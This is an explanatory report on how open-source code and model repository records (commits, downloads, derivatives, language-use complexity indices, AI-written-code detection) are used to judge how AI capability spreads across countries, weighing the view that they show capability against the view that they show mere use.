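# What open-source contribution patterns reveal about the spread of AI capabilities across borders

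## Open-source repositories, open weights and the spread of AI capability

Open-source software is published with its source code under a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and pass it on. Much of the software behind modern artificial intelligence is open source, and since about 2019 developers have also put trained AI models online for others to download. The two dominant sites are GitHub, which hosts code and belongs to Microsoft, and Hugging Face, which hosts models. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) cites GitHub's own figure of more than 150 million developers and over 420 million projects. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. Hugging Face's largest Chinese counterpart, ModelScope, belongs to the technology company Alibaba.

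Both sites keep public logs of who published what, who changed it and how often people downloaded it. Researchers and governments use these logs to judge capability diffusion, the spread across countries of the ability to use, adapt, train or build tools for AI models. How much the logs can reveal about this is disputed, and part of the dispute is about what each number counts.

### What a code repository records

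A repository is an online folder that holds a project's files and a history of every change to them. For example, PyTorch's repository holds the code for a library that researchers use to build and train neural networks. The library runs a network's arithmetic on graphics chips and automatically works out how training should adjust the network.

A commit, the basic entry in a project's history, is a change to one or more files. Git, the program that keeps the history, gives each commit a unique ID and records who made it and when, according to GitHub's glossary. In July 2025, the *GitHub / pytorch / pytorch* page on Ecosyste.ms, an automated index of open-source projects, listed 79,813 commits by 5,024 authors, an average of about 16 each.

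Most outsiders cannot commit to PyTorch directly. They copy the repository to their own account, which is called making a fork, then change the copy and open a pull request proposing that the project adopt the change. The project's maintainers accept or reject it. A fork includes the original repository's commit history. One user's fork of PyTorch showed 103,178 commits in August 2026, but that user need not have written any of them.

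An issue is a reported problem, a suggestion or a question, and anyone with an account can open one on a public project. By November 2025, PyTorch had 16,552 issues from 4,872 accounts and 44,855 pull requests from 2,660 accounts, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / pytorch / pytorch issue stats*. Starring a project takes the least effort, since a user marks it as interesting with one click. Good First Issue's *pytorch repositories* listed PyTorch with 99,916 stars and 27,795 forks in May 2026.

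These numbers reflect different amounts of work. Ye and Zhou rank commits highest, then issues, then stars. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles AI statistics for governments, counts commits to measure collaboration on public AI projects. Its method note *GitHub data* treats forks as a sign of a project's impact and stars as a sign of its popularity.

### What a model repository records

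Hugging Face also stores models in Git repositories, so each model has a commit history, much as PyTorch does. These repositories mainly contain weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a model of about 28 billion weights that handles text and images, is a representative example. In the second half of 2026, Hugging Face showed some 7.67 million downloads for it and about 19,400 likes, the site's equivalent of stars. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the server counts a download whenever it receives a request for certain marker files, by default a small configuration file. The totals do not merge repeated requests from the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, so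 the 7.67 million downloads could come from far fewer people.

A derivative is a model made by adapting another model's weights. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* distinguishes four kinds. A fine-tune is trained further on new data. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how the original model behaves. A quantized version stores the same weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. One derivative of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is *Qwen3.8 27B FP8*, a version in a more compact format released by Unsloth, an outside group.

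The publisher of a derivative can name the parent model in a field on its page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses these entries to draw family trees across 1.86 million models. But the field is optional, and counts differ by source. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives while Alibaba put the number at more than 300,000, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate that 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day in the first seven months of that year.

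The choice of whom to credit for a download can also change a country's standing by itself. A download of Unsloth's version of an Alibaba model can be credited to either company. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) treats both options as valid and, in some analyses, credits the developer of the original model.

### Code shows the making, weights are the finished product

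A programmer can read PyTorch's code to see how it works, and its commit history to see who changed each line and when. A model's weights are billions of numbers produced by a training run. Reading them doesn't show how the model works, what data the developer used, which attempts it discarded or the order in which it worked.

The commit logs show this difference. Hugging Face recorded one user's copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier Alibaba model, as a single commit. The commit added 1,010 lines of description. Each of the fifteen weight files appears as three added lines that only point to the real file in separate storage.

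Some developers publish the missing parts, but the practice has declined. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, models without such disclosure were downloaded more than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is typical of the newer kind. NVIDIA's description of the model notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the pretraining datasets or how they were collected and labelled.

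Ye and Zhou measured the effect on collaboration by comparing 1.43 million GitHub repositories with 1.44 million on Hugging Face, after removing known bots. The average GitHub repository had 1,464 commits and the average model repository 10.65. A few repositories with very many commits inflate both averages, so the medians, 24 and 2, are a fairer comparison. Among people who committed to models published by organisations, 79.55% belonged to the organisation, 19.36% were Hugging Face staff and 1.09% were outsiders. Ye and Zhou cite a 2018 finding that outsiders made 56.7% of commits to company-owned software projects. The 1.09% is a share of people and the 56.7% is a share of commits, but that difference does not explain so wide a gap.

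The two platforms also differ in what users write to each other. GitHub users most often report bugs (42.7% of messages) and suggest improvements (28.2%), while Hugging Face users most often ask how to get a model working (40.0%) and share test results (22.3%).

The ten practitioners whom Ye and Zhou interviewed gave reasons that seem likely to last. Nobody can compare two versions of a weights file line by line, assign separate layers of a network to separate volunteers, or repeat a training run exactly. One interviewee's company had spent over 500 million dollars in a year, 70% of it on compute, meaning chips and processing time. Still, the low commit counts are partly due to companies training models on their own machines and uploading the result. The public log therefore records little of the work, and two commits on a model page don't show that little effort went into the model.

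### Four abilities and the traces they leave

"AI capability" covers at least four abilities, and a country can have one without the others.

Using a model means running one that somebody else made, and downloads are the public trace of that use. Hugging Face's download counts miss a great deal because they cover only activity on its own site. They leave out people who reach a model through a paid online service, copies that companies pass around internally and users of ModelScope.

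Adapting a model produces a derivative, which can be anything from a mechanical conversion that takes an afternoon to a long retraining for a new language or a medical task. Simply counting derivatives gives them all equal weight.

People who build the tools that train and run models leave commits and accepted pull requests in projects such as PyTorch or vLLM, a program that serves models to many users at once. These are the most informative traces of individual skill, because a maintainer has usually read the work and judged it good enough. But much tool-building is invisible because companies also write such software in private.

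Training a leading model from scratch is visible in open repositories only if the developer publishes the weights. It then appears as a strong new model that is not derived from an existing one. Such a release is good evidence of the developer's capability but weak evidence of capability elsewhere in the same country. The absence of such releases proves little, because a company that sells access to its model may prefer to publish nothing.

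Published weights give a country the first two abilities fairly directly. The other two depend on the skill needed to make a model, which is different from having the finished model.

### Why a published file crosses borders so cheaply

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and when it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Street lighting is the textbook case. Wladawsky-Berger (2024), in *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software*, quotes the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, who call open-source software "a global public good". Its existence is something of a puzzle. Standard theory expects widely useful goods only where the maker can charge for them, as Advisor Perspectives' *Open source software worth lot more than you pay for it* (2024) points out. (Companies do have motives for giving models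 away, which belong to the view that sponsors decide what spreads.)

The three economists also estimated the cost of replacing widely used open-source programs, in figures that Willison (2025) quotes. Rewriting each program once would cost 4.15 billion dollars. If every firm that uses the programs had to write its own, the cost would be 8.8 trillion dollars, about 2,100 times as much. The gap is so large because the software is a public good, which thousands of firms can use without wearing it out. The 2024 estimate covers software, not model weights. Hugging Face wrote in 2026 that similar dynamics were emerging for open models, but gave no comparable figure.

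Weights share most of these properties. The compact version of Qwen3.8-27B, which stores each number in one byte, is a file of roughly 28 gigabytes. Anyone who can reach the site can download it in about forty minutes on an ordinary 100-megabit line, and one more user in Nairobi or Hanoi does not noticeably raise Alibaba's costs. Publishers can restrict access, but this is uncommon. Ye and Zhou found 18,489 models that required permission, a little over one per cent of the total they identified.

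Running a model, unlike copying its weights, ties up a chip that others then can't use. In November 2026, the programmer Willison was running Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop. The largest model in the same family has 2.4 trillion weights, far too many for any laptop. It can be copied as freely as the smaller model, but far fewer people have the hardware to run it. Hugging Face showed about 27,000 downloads for the largest model and 7.67 million for the smaller one.

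### Three views of the records, and where they part

Some researchers use the records to track how AI capability spreads. Lambert and Brand (2026) use downloads, derivatives and other measures for about 1,500 leading open models to show who builds and adopts them. By their figures, Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. On this view, a country whose developers publish, adapt and contribute more each year is becoming more capable.

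A more sceptical view is that the records show use of AI models rather than the ability to build them. The best support for this view is Ye and Zhou's finding that people adapt finished models for their own purposes and contribute almost nothing back. A country could therefore rank high in downloads without being able to train a model of its own.

The sponsor view focuses on companies that fund work on open projects or publish models at their own expense. Osborne (2025), in *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, attributes part of the growth of open-source AI to this kind of commercial activity. Longpre and colleagues found that downloads are also highly concentrated, with 2,875 of some 1.88 million models on the site drawing 49.6% of all downloads. If a few firms decide what to release, the spread of capability depends on their plans and can stop when those plans change.

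The views differ on how far to trust the counts. A download records only a request for a file, and a contributor's country is often self-reported. These records can show where AI capability has spread only if their errors are small, or at least similar across countries.

They also disagree about whether taking part in open-source work teaches people to train models. If fixing PyTorch or fine-tuning Qwen builds the skills needed to make a new model, the gap that sceptics see between using models and being able to build them will close with time. But if the main obstacle is a lack of money and chips, practice will not remove it.

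Governments and platforms have at times cut off users in particular countries, which provides something close to an experiment. Capability that had spread to those countries should outlast the loss of access, while work that relied only on using others' tools, or on a distant sponsor, should suffer quickly.

The remaining disagreement is about restriction. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied, so controls have to apply before publication, to the sites that host the files, or to the chips that run them. Rules aimed at a handful of sponsors would cover most of the flow if the sponsor view is right, but much less if many developers in many countries can already train good models.

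## The view that contributions show where AI capability has spread

The main argument for using contribution records to track where AI capability has spread is that writing useful code takes skill. Someone who fixes a fault in PyTorch has to understand the library, its programming language and the chips it runs on. Downloading the code doesn't give anyone that understanding, which stays with the programmer in the country where they live. On this view, if a country's programmers commit more code each year, and harder code, the country has more skill each year, even if no company there has ever published a model.

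Most commits have nothing to do with AI, but holders of the view argue that AI work draws on the same skills as other demanding software work. There is some evidence for this. *The Geography of Open Source Software* (Wachs, Schueller and colleagues, 2021) ranked countries by open-source contributors per head and by AI research papers per head. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 across 183 countries, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

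### Where the developers live

Wachs and colleagues began with 1,124,874 GitHub accounts that had made at least 100 commits over 2019 and 2020, or about one a week. They looked for a location in each user's GitHub profile, then in a linked Twitter account, then in the email address, counting an address ending in .jp as Japanese. This placed 587,852 people in a country and left almost half the accounts without one. People also do not always tell the truth in their profiles.

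They set the result beside two older counts, one of them from SourceForge, an earlier code-sharing site.

| Share of active contributors (%) | SourceForge, 2008 | GitHub, 2010 | GitHub, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1 | 38.7 | 24.6 |
| China | 3.1 | under 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Germany | 8.1 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| India | 1.9 | under 2.2 | 5.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.1 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Brazil | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
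| Russia | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 |

The American share of the world's contributors fell by 14 points in eleven years, and the gains went mostly to Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe. The San Francisco Bay Area's share fell from more than 7% in 2010 to about 3.7% in 2021. The worldwide total was growing fast, so the number of contributors in America may also have risen.

Active contributors are much less evenly spread relative to population. Iceland had 105 per 100,000 people, Switzerland 84, the United States 44, Russia 18 and Brazil 12. China's 5.8% share works out to between two and three per 100,000.

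Developers also cluster within countries. Wachs and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where contributors are spread across regions in proportion to population, to 1, where they all live in the least populated region. European countries averaged 0.41 for open-source contributors, 0.23 for workers in high-tech industries and 0.09 for people with higher education. Contributors also clustered strongly in China, India, Russia and Brazil. In India, for example, open-source skill has spread to certain states rather than to the whole country.

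The number of open-source contributors per head in a country is related to wealth, but not only to wealth. Income per head, internet access and population account for about 63% of the differences between countries. Adding the United Nations' index of human development and a measure of how sophisticated a country's exports are raises the figure to about 80%. Estonia and Bahrain have similar average incomes, yet Estonia has nearly a hundred times as many contributors per head. The counts therefore reflect more than income, as they must if they are to show where capability has spread. Wachs and colleagues could not tell whether open-source work makes a country more advanced or the other way round.

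### What kind of software a country writes

A headcount gives a hundred people who build simple web pages the same weight as a hundred who write control software for aircraft. In *The software complexity of nations*, Juhász, Wachs and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference using economic complexity, a method economists had developed for exports. It infers what a country is able to do from the mix of things it does. César Hidalgo, one of the four researchers, compared countries to kitchens in a GitHub interview. An outsider can't look into the cupboards but can judge from the dishes whether a kitchen has rare ingredients and good knives.

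Their main data are GitHub's quarterly counts, from 2020 to 2023, of how many developers in each country uploaded code in each programming language. GitHub assigns the country from the developer's IP address. This avoids the trouble with profiles, but developers who route their traffic through another country may still be assigned to the wrong one. After cleaning, the data covered 163 countries and 150 languages.

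Programmers rarely use one language alone, so the researchers grouped languages that appear together in the same repositories. They gave every repository equal weight so that a few projects with many languages would not distort the groups. This produced 59 bundles. One contains HTML, CSS and JavaScript for web pages, another pairs Python with Jupyter Notebook for data science, and another contains C and Assembly for low-level software.

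The next step is to find each country's specialities. Let X(c,k) be the number of developers in country c who upload code in bundle k, X(c) the country's total, X(k) the bundle's total and X the total for the world. The formula for comparative advantage is:

R(c,k) = [X(c,k) × X] / [X(c) × X(k)]

R is the bundle's share of the country's developers divided by the bundle's share of the world's developers. A country specialises in a bundle if R is 1 or more. Because the calculation divides by the country's total, a large country doesn't get a higher R just by having more programmers.

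This invented world has three countries with 100 developers each, and three languages represent the bundles. R is in brackets.

| | Assembly | Rust | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20 (2.00) | 40 (1.33) | 40 (0.67) |
| Country B | 4 (0.40) | 32 (1.07) | 64 (1.07) |
| Country C | 6 (0.60) | 18 (0.60) | 76 (1.27) |
| World | 30 | 90 | 180 |

For example, if a fifth of country A's developers use Assembly, compared with a tenth of developers worldwide, R is 2. In this example, country A specialises in Assembly and Rust, B in Rust and Python, and C in Python only.

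The complexity index then scores countries and languages together. A country's score is the average score of its specialities, and a language's score is the average score of the countries that specialise in it. In symbols, with M(c,k) equal to 1 where country c specialises in bundle k and 0 elsewhere:

Country score(c) = [sum over k of M(c,k) × bundle score(k)] / number of c's specialities

Bundle score(k) = [sum over c of M(c,k) × country score(c)] / number of countries specialised in k

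Each definition depends on the other, and one way to solve them is by repeated averaging. Each country's first score is its number of specialities, which is 2 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Assembly then scores 2, Rust 2 and Python 1.5. Averaging the scores of each country's specialities gives A 2, B 1.75 and C 1.5. Repeating this alone would make the countries' scores converge, so after each round one subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. After a few rounds the scores settle at about 1.31 for A, −0.19 for B and −1.12 for C.

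All three countries have 100 developers, so counting developers would rank them equally. Country B has as many specialities as A but ends up below average because it shares one of them with C, which has no other speciality. C comes last even though it has the most Python programmers.

That last result matters for AI because Python is the usual language of machine learning. The index gives higher scores to rare specialities, and Hidalgo used a country that writes Python and JavaScript as an example of one with common specialities. A country that put all its effort into AI research in Python could therefore score badly.

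The published ranking shows the same problem. GitHub lists Germany first with 1.739, followed by Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and France, and then the United States with 1.695. The top eight scores are within about 0.05 of each other, so their order means little. But mainland China is not in the top twenty, although Chinese developers publish the most downloaded open models. This may be partly because Chinese programmers also use other sites. The index measures how broad and unusual a country's public software skills are, and a country can be very good at AI without scoring high on that.

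Juhász and colleagues then asked whether the index provides information about economies that older measures don't. They compared it with complexity indices built from exports, patents and research papers, holding population and natural resources constant. In the analyses of inequality and emissions, they also held income constant.

| Outcome | Countries | Coefficient, software index alone | Coefficient with the other three indices added |
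|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head (log) | 93 | 0.343 | 0.125, significant |
| Income inequality (Gini coefficient) | 48 | −1.038 | −0.920, significant |
| Greenhouse gases per unit of GDP (log) | 92 | −0.115 | −0.072, not significant |

Countries with more complex software are richer, even among countries with similar exports, patents and research. The export index and the controls together explain about 69% of the variation in GDP per head, and adding the software index raises this to about 75%. Countries with more complex software also have less income inequality. The link between software complexity and emissions disappears once the research index is added, because the software and research indexes overlap.

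Older measures do not capture the software capabilities of India and Russia. On scales from −1 to 1, Russia scores 0.112 for the complexity of its exports, which are mostly natural resources, and 0.872 for software. India scores −0.633 for research and 0.606 for software.

The researchers repeated the GDP and inequality models with an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect the outcome only through software complexity, and got similar results. The evidence is still mainly a comparison of countries at one moment. Neither the software index nor the export index predicted economic growth over 2020 to 2023. The researchers argue that four years is too short for a measure that barely changes from year to year.

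Their most useful result on how capability spreads concerns which bundles countries move into. They measured how close two bundles are by how often the same countries specialise in both. In the invented example, Rust and Python have a proximity of 0.5, because two countries specialise in each and one specialises in both. Assembly and Python have a proximity of 0. Country C should therefore find it easier to move into Rust than into Assembly.

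In practice, countries were more likely to move into bundles close to what they already did. Only 42 of 764 possible moves into a new bundle, about 5.5%, happened between 2020 and 2023. For a bundle one standard deviation closer than average, the chance of entry was 7.2 percentage points higher, at 12 or 13%. Countries were also less likely to lose specialities that were close to their others. Closeness alone explained only about 1% of the variation in entry.

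China gained several specialities over the period and Britain changed little. Russia lost several, and Juhász and colleagues think this is probably because developers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If they are right, this supports the idea that the records reflect where skilled people are. It also suggests that countries gradually build new capabilities close to those they already have, rather than all gaining them at once when someone posts a file.

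### Does contributing do anything for a country?

If contributions reflect real skill, a rise in contributions should come with other signs of skill, such as new technology firms. This is hard to show because rich, well-educated countries tend to have more of both. The economist Frank Nagle found a case in France where contributions rose for a reason that had little to do with the state of the country's technology.

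In September 2012 the French prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, signed a directive, Circulaire 5608, telling government departments to consider open-source software whenever they bought or substantially revised their systems. The purpose was to save money. Nagle (2019), in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, compared France with 20 other countries in the European Union before and after the directive, using GitHub commits from 2009 to 2016. The method is called difference-in-differences. Its basic equation is:

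Y = β₁ × Treated + β₂ × Post + β₃ × (Treated × Post) + controls + error

Y is, for example, the number of commits from a country in a month. Treated is 1 for France and 0 for other countries, and Post is 1 after the directive and 0 before. β₁ measures the difference between France and the other countries before the directive, β₂ measures the change common to all countries, and β₃ measures the extra change in France.

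That extra rise was 50,000 to 57,000 commits a month. Between 67 and 245 more people a month made their first contribution, so existing contributors did not account for all of the rise. Commits outside office hours grew at about the same pace as those within them, which suggests that both hobbyists and employees responded. Nagle estimated that paying programmers to write the extra code would cost nearly 20 million dollars a year, assuming one line per commit.

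Comparing absolute numbers of commits can mislead, because GitHub was growing everywhere and a large country adds more commits than a small one when both grow at the same rate. Nagle therefore also built a "synthetic France", a weighted mixture of other countries chosen to match the real one before the directive. In that period the mixture averaged 20,659 commits a month and France 20,656. Afterwards France had more commits than the mixture in most months. Italy, which passed a very similar law a month before France and then largely ignored it, showed no significant extra rise in commits. Together, these results are good evidence that the directive raised French contributions.

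The evidence that the extra contributions changed the French economy is much weaker. Nagle estimated that the directive led to 9 to 18% more new IT companies a year, 6.6 to 14% more people in IT jobs and 5 to 16% fewer software patents. The increase in jobs works out to 48 to 102 for each new contributor on GitHub. Nagle responds that GitHub shows only some of the new contributors and that companies adopting open-source software hire staff who never contribute. But such a high ratio makes it more likely that something else in France increased both contributors and IT jobs. The directive also had no significant direct effect on the share of firms using open-source software. Nagle acknowledges that none of his three tests of this chain of effects establishes cause by itself.

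He and two colleagues later studied the same question across many countries. In *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, Wright, Nagle and Greenstein (2023) used instrumental variables to separate the effect of GitHub activity on new companies from the effect of prosperity on both. They found that a country with more GitHub activity had more new technology ventures the following year, and that these ventures were of higher quality and more global in their aims. An earlier version by Nagle and Greenstein (2020) found that a 1% rise in commits led to 0.1 to 0.5% more technology ventures, 0.6% more financing deals and 0.3% more acquisitions of technology companies. In a country that founds 1,000 technology companies a year, 10% more commits would therefore mean roughly 10 to 50 more companies.

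Wright and colleagues say that they "cannot reject a causal interpretation", a weaker claim than showing causation. They also found that open source adds to a country's existing strengths rather than replacing them, so a country needs skilled people before it gains much. This fits the finding of Juhász and colleagues that countries move into software close to what they already write. Both results suggest that open source helps capability spread more among countries that already have a good deal of it than among others.

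This work supports the general claim that contributions correlate with technical ability, but none of it is about AI specifically. The French data end in 2016, years before open-weight language models existed. Applying the claim to AI requires assuming that the correlation holds there too. Whether contributing also teaches people to train models is a separate question.

### Reading the code instead of counting it

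The studies discussed so far count people or commits. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Science*, examined the contents of commits to see how far one AI capability, writing code with the help of a model, had spread in six countries.

They trained a classifier to tell whether a person or a model had written a function, a self-contained block of code that does one job. For human examples, they used Python functions from 2018, before any model could write code well, and some later ones known to be human. To make AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in plain English and a different model write a new function from that description, so that both versions did the same job. Using two models kept the AI version from copying the original too closely, which would have made the training data misleading.

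Another model, GraphCodeBERT, turned each function into a long list of numbers that reflects its wording and how data moves through it, and the classifier learned to separate the two groups. On functions it had not seen, the classifier scored 0.96 on a standard test, which means it would rate a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one about 96% of the time. It also recognised code from models released after data collection ended, though somewhat less accurately.

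Daniotti et al. then applied their classifier for AI-written code to 5 million functions from 31 million commits made between 2019 and 2024. They included 100,097 American developers and, for each of China, France, Germany, India and Russia, a random sample of 2,000 developers a year. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23 to 24% in France and Germany, 20% in India, and less in China and Russia. The American lead was shrinking, and India was catching up quickly after a slow start.

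A commit log could not have shown this difference. An American and an Indian developer who each commit ten functions look the same in the log, but on these figures AI would have written about three of the American's functions and two of the Indian's. The measure also depends much less on how active a country's programmers are, because it is a share of the code they write. However, comparing countries this way depends on the classifier making similar mistakes in each. If programmers in one country write in a style closer to a model's, the measure will overstate their use of AI.

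The low figures for China and Russia need careful interpretation. Daniotti et al. point out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic block users there and that censorship limits use further, although many people get around these limits with VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. Chinese programmers also work on Gitee, a local alternative to GitHub that the study did not cover. The figures also stop at the end of 2024, before Chinese open models overtook American ones. Chinese developers can use these models without a foreign account. The same classifier might well rank the countries differently if run on code from 2026.

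The researchers estimated the effect on output by comparing each American developer's work at different times, adjusting for trends that affected everyone. Going from no AI use to the American average of 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter and 2.7% more new combinations of software libraries. They interpret the new combinations as a sign that developers were trying unfamiliar kinds of work. If the extra commits are as valuable as ordinary ones, the gain would be worth $23 billion to $38 billion a year in the United States. The researchers think errors in measuring AI use make their estimates too low, and experiments that time programmers on set tasks have generally found larger effects.

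The gains went entirely to experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Developers new to GitHub used AI for more of their code (37%, compared with 27% for the most experienced), but the newcomers' output did not change significantly. Daniotti et al. suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

This result supports the idea that skill is what counts, since a model's help did little for people who lacked it. Countries that already had experienced programmers would therefore gain the most from the spread of AI tools. But the capability view assumes that code is evidence of its author's skill, and that assumption weakens as models write more of the code. When a newcomer has a model write a third of the functions, a commit shows less about the newcomer's ability than it did in 2018. Jermain Kaminski, who co-wrote the complexity study,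 raised a related question in an interview with GitHub, saying that AI assistants might let countries move into unfamiliar software faster or might favour the countries with the best AI infrastructure.

The measure also covers only the use of AI, not the ability to adapt or train a model.

### From spread to the case against restriction

Some people who accept that capability has spread go on to argue that governments can no longer contain it. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes this case for the United States, where officials and companies have been debating whether developers should be allowed to publish the weights of their most advanced models.

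For most of a decade, the United States has tried to keep a lead by controlling access to key technologies, above all advanced chips. Just Security argues that this made sense when there was a single frontier and the United States controlled it. Chinese companies have since released a series of capable open-weight models despite the controls, and their models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. Innovation now happens through published weights, communities that adapt them and developer networks that "span every continent", so denying access is unlikely to succeed.

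According to the article, most governments, universities and small companies will never have the money to train a leading model, and many can't afford closed ones, so they will adapt open models to their own languages and laws. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these users would turn to Chinese models, and China would gain the influence over standards and security that comes with supplying them. The article argues that restriction would not slow China down and that the United States would lose its central position.

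The evidence on contributions supports part of this view. People able to adapt a model live in many countries, and no government has authority over all of them. A rule that stopped American developers from publishing would not affect Brazilian or Indian programmers who had already downloaded the weights of Chinese models.

The same evidence gives less support to Just Security's claim that export controls can no longer determine who leads. Its proof is the success of Chinese companies, a fairly small number of firms in one country with a great deal of money and engineering talent. Developers on every continent may be downloading and adapting their models, but this does not show that those developers could have made them. The article accepts that controls on equipment for making advanced chips still impose real costs and delays. Even if published weights cannot be recalled, control over chips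 could still limit who can train the next generation of models.

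## The view that contributions show use rather than capability

Sceptics argue that download totals show demand for a model, but not whether the people who downloaded it could have made it. This objection applies to figures such as those Fortune (2026) reported in August 2026, when it said Alibaba's open-weight models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months and had become "the world's No. 1 artificial-intelligence model". It also applies to Longpre and colleagues' history of Hugging Face downloads, which they present as a way to measure how AI capability spreads.

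Downloading and running a model takes very little knowledge. A programmer who wants to use Qwen3.8-27B types its name into a few lines of Python, and the program fetches the weights and runs the model. The programmer doesn't need to know what data Alibaba trained it on or how long the training took. A country with a million such programmers could top the download tables even if none of its companies could train a comparable model.

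The records can also understate a country's capability, and in 2026 published weights alone would have badly understated that of the United States. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the largest open model that any American developer trained from scratch had fewer than 130 billion weights in five of the first seven months of 2026. The largest Chinese one had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion, depending on the month. But Anthropic, an American company, was selling a closed model that scored higher than any open one. The top four models on a widely used index of model ability were all closed on 1 September, according to Mozilla's report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

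### What published weights leave out

A developer who publishes only the weights keeps back most of what went into the training run.

Open releases usually leave out the training data. In August 2026, Mozilla checked 16 notable ones against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which asks developers to describe their data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a similar system. None of the 16 did so. The practitioners Ye and Zhou interviewed said that companies treat good training data as property to protect. Some pay outsiders to collect the first batch, but then refine it, train on it and add to it entirely in-house.

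The training code is often missing too. PyTorch is public, but a company also writes its own programs to clean the data, divide the work among thousands of chips and restart a run that has crashed.

Weights don't show the experiments that failed either. Before a large run, developers usually try different data mixtures and settings on smaller models and keep what works. Downloaders benefit from those choices without learning which alternatives the developer rejected, or why, so a team that wants to train the next model has to repeat many of the failed experiments. Downloading the weights also doesn't provide the chips used to train them.

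Some developers publish much more. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, releases its weights, its training data and copies of its models from several stages of training. In August 2026, Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's storage to almost two petabytes, about 70,000 times the size of the compact Qwen3.8-27B file. That space holds all of Ai2's models and datasets, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some idea of how much a weights file leaves out. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Secrecy about data and code is therefore a choice, and the sceptics would have a weaker case if more developers followed Ai2.

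### Why know-how stays with people and firms

Some know-how would not spread even with complete publication, because nobody has written it down. An engineer who has run many training jobs may see from a graph that a run is about to fail, or guess which of a dozen settings is to blame. People mostly learn this by working beside others who can already do it, so the skill moves when an engineer changes jobs or emigrates, or when a company opens an office abroad. Russia's loss of software specialities after 2022, which Juhász and colleagues attribute to developers leaving, fits this account.

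Ye and Zhou's interviews help explain why the experience builds up inside a few companies. Volunteers can't each train one part of a model, so a single team has to do the training. Large companies rarely work together because they compete. One interviewee also thought it would be nearly impossible to negotiate how a joint project should divide credit among whoever supplied the chips, the data and the methods. Another said that start-ups are unlikely to publish their models because the model is all they have to sell, although Moonshot, a start-up, publishes its weights.

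The interviews are good evidence about what keeps outsiders from joining in. But there were only ten, and they did not cover what happened to a company's know-how when its engineers left. That part of the argument rests mostly on reasoning, with some support from cases like Russia's.

### What people download

Many of the sceptics' best numbers come from *State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, Hugging Face's review of its own site, which covers the first seven months of the year. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises the findings. The site grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million public models. Of these, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5%, roughly 44,000 models, received 99.2% of all downloads.

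Downloads are very unequal even among the most popular models. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman looked at the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten accounted for 24.8% of the group's downloads and the top 100 for 53.4%.

The number of models a country publishes is a poor sign of capability, since hardly anyone uses most of them. A country's share of downloads depends on a small number of files, and one popular release can change it. This concentration means that a large download total reflects the work of a few developers rather than a whole country, but it is not in itself evidence against capability. A few programs dominate ordinary software as well, and the people who write them are highly skilled.

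Model size matters more for the sceptics' argument. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights accounted for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion accounted for 1%. The small ones mostly do search, tagging and document processing, according to Hugging Face. The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can find other sentences with a similar meaning. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about half of what Alibaba reported over six months for all of its more than 460 models.

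A company that adds a search box to its website may download a model hundreds of times without employing anyone who could train one. Download totals therefore mainly reflect routine software work.

The 83% figure understates how much people use large models. Automated test systems can download the same small model every time they run, and there are far more small models than large ones. Hugging Face cites figures showing that a typical leading model with 1 to 9 billion weights gets only about four times as many downloads as one with more than 100 billion. One copy of a large model on a company's server can also serve thousands of people.

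Likes indicate which models developers find interesting, while downloads indicate which ones their software depends on. Only one model is among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none date from 2026. The small search model has 5,156 likes, about one for every 300,000 downloads this year, while Qwen3.8-27B has about one for every 400. Developers tend to like a model in the weeks after its release, but downloads build up over years as programs repeatedly fetch the same file.

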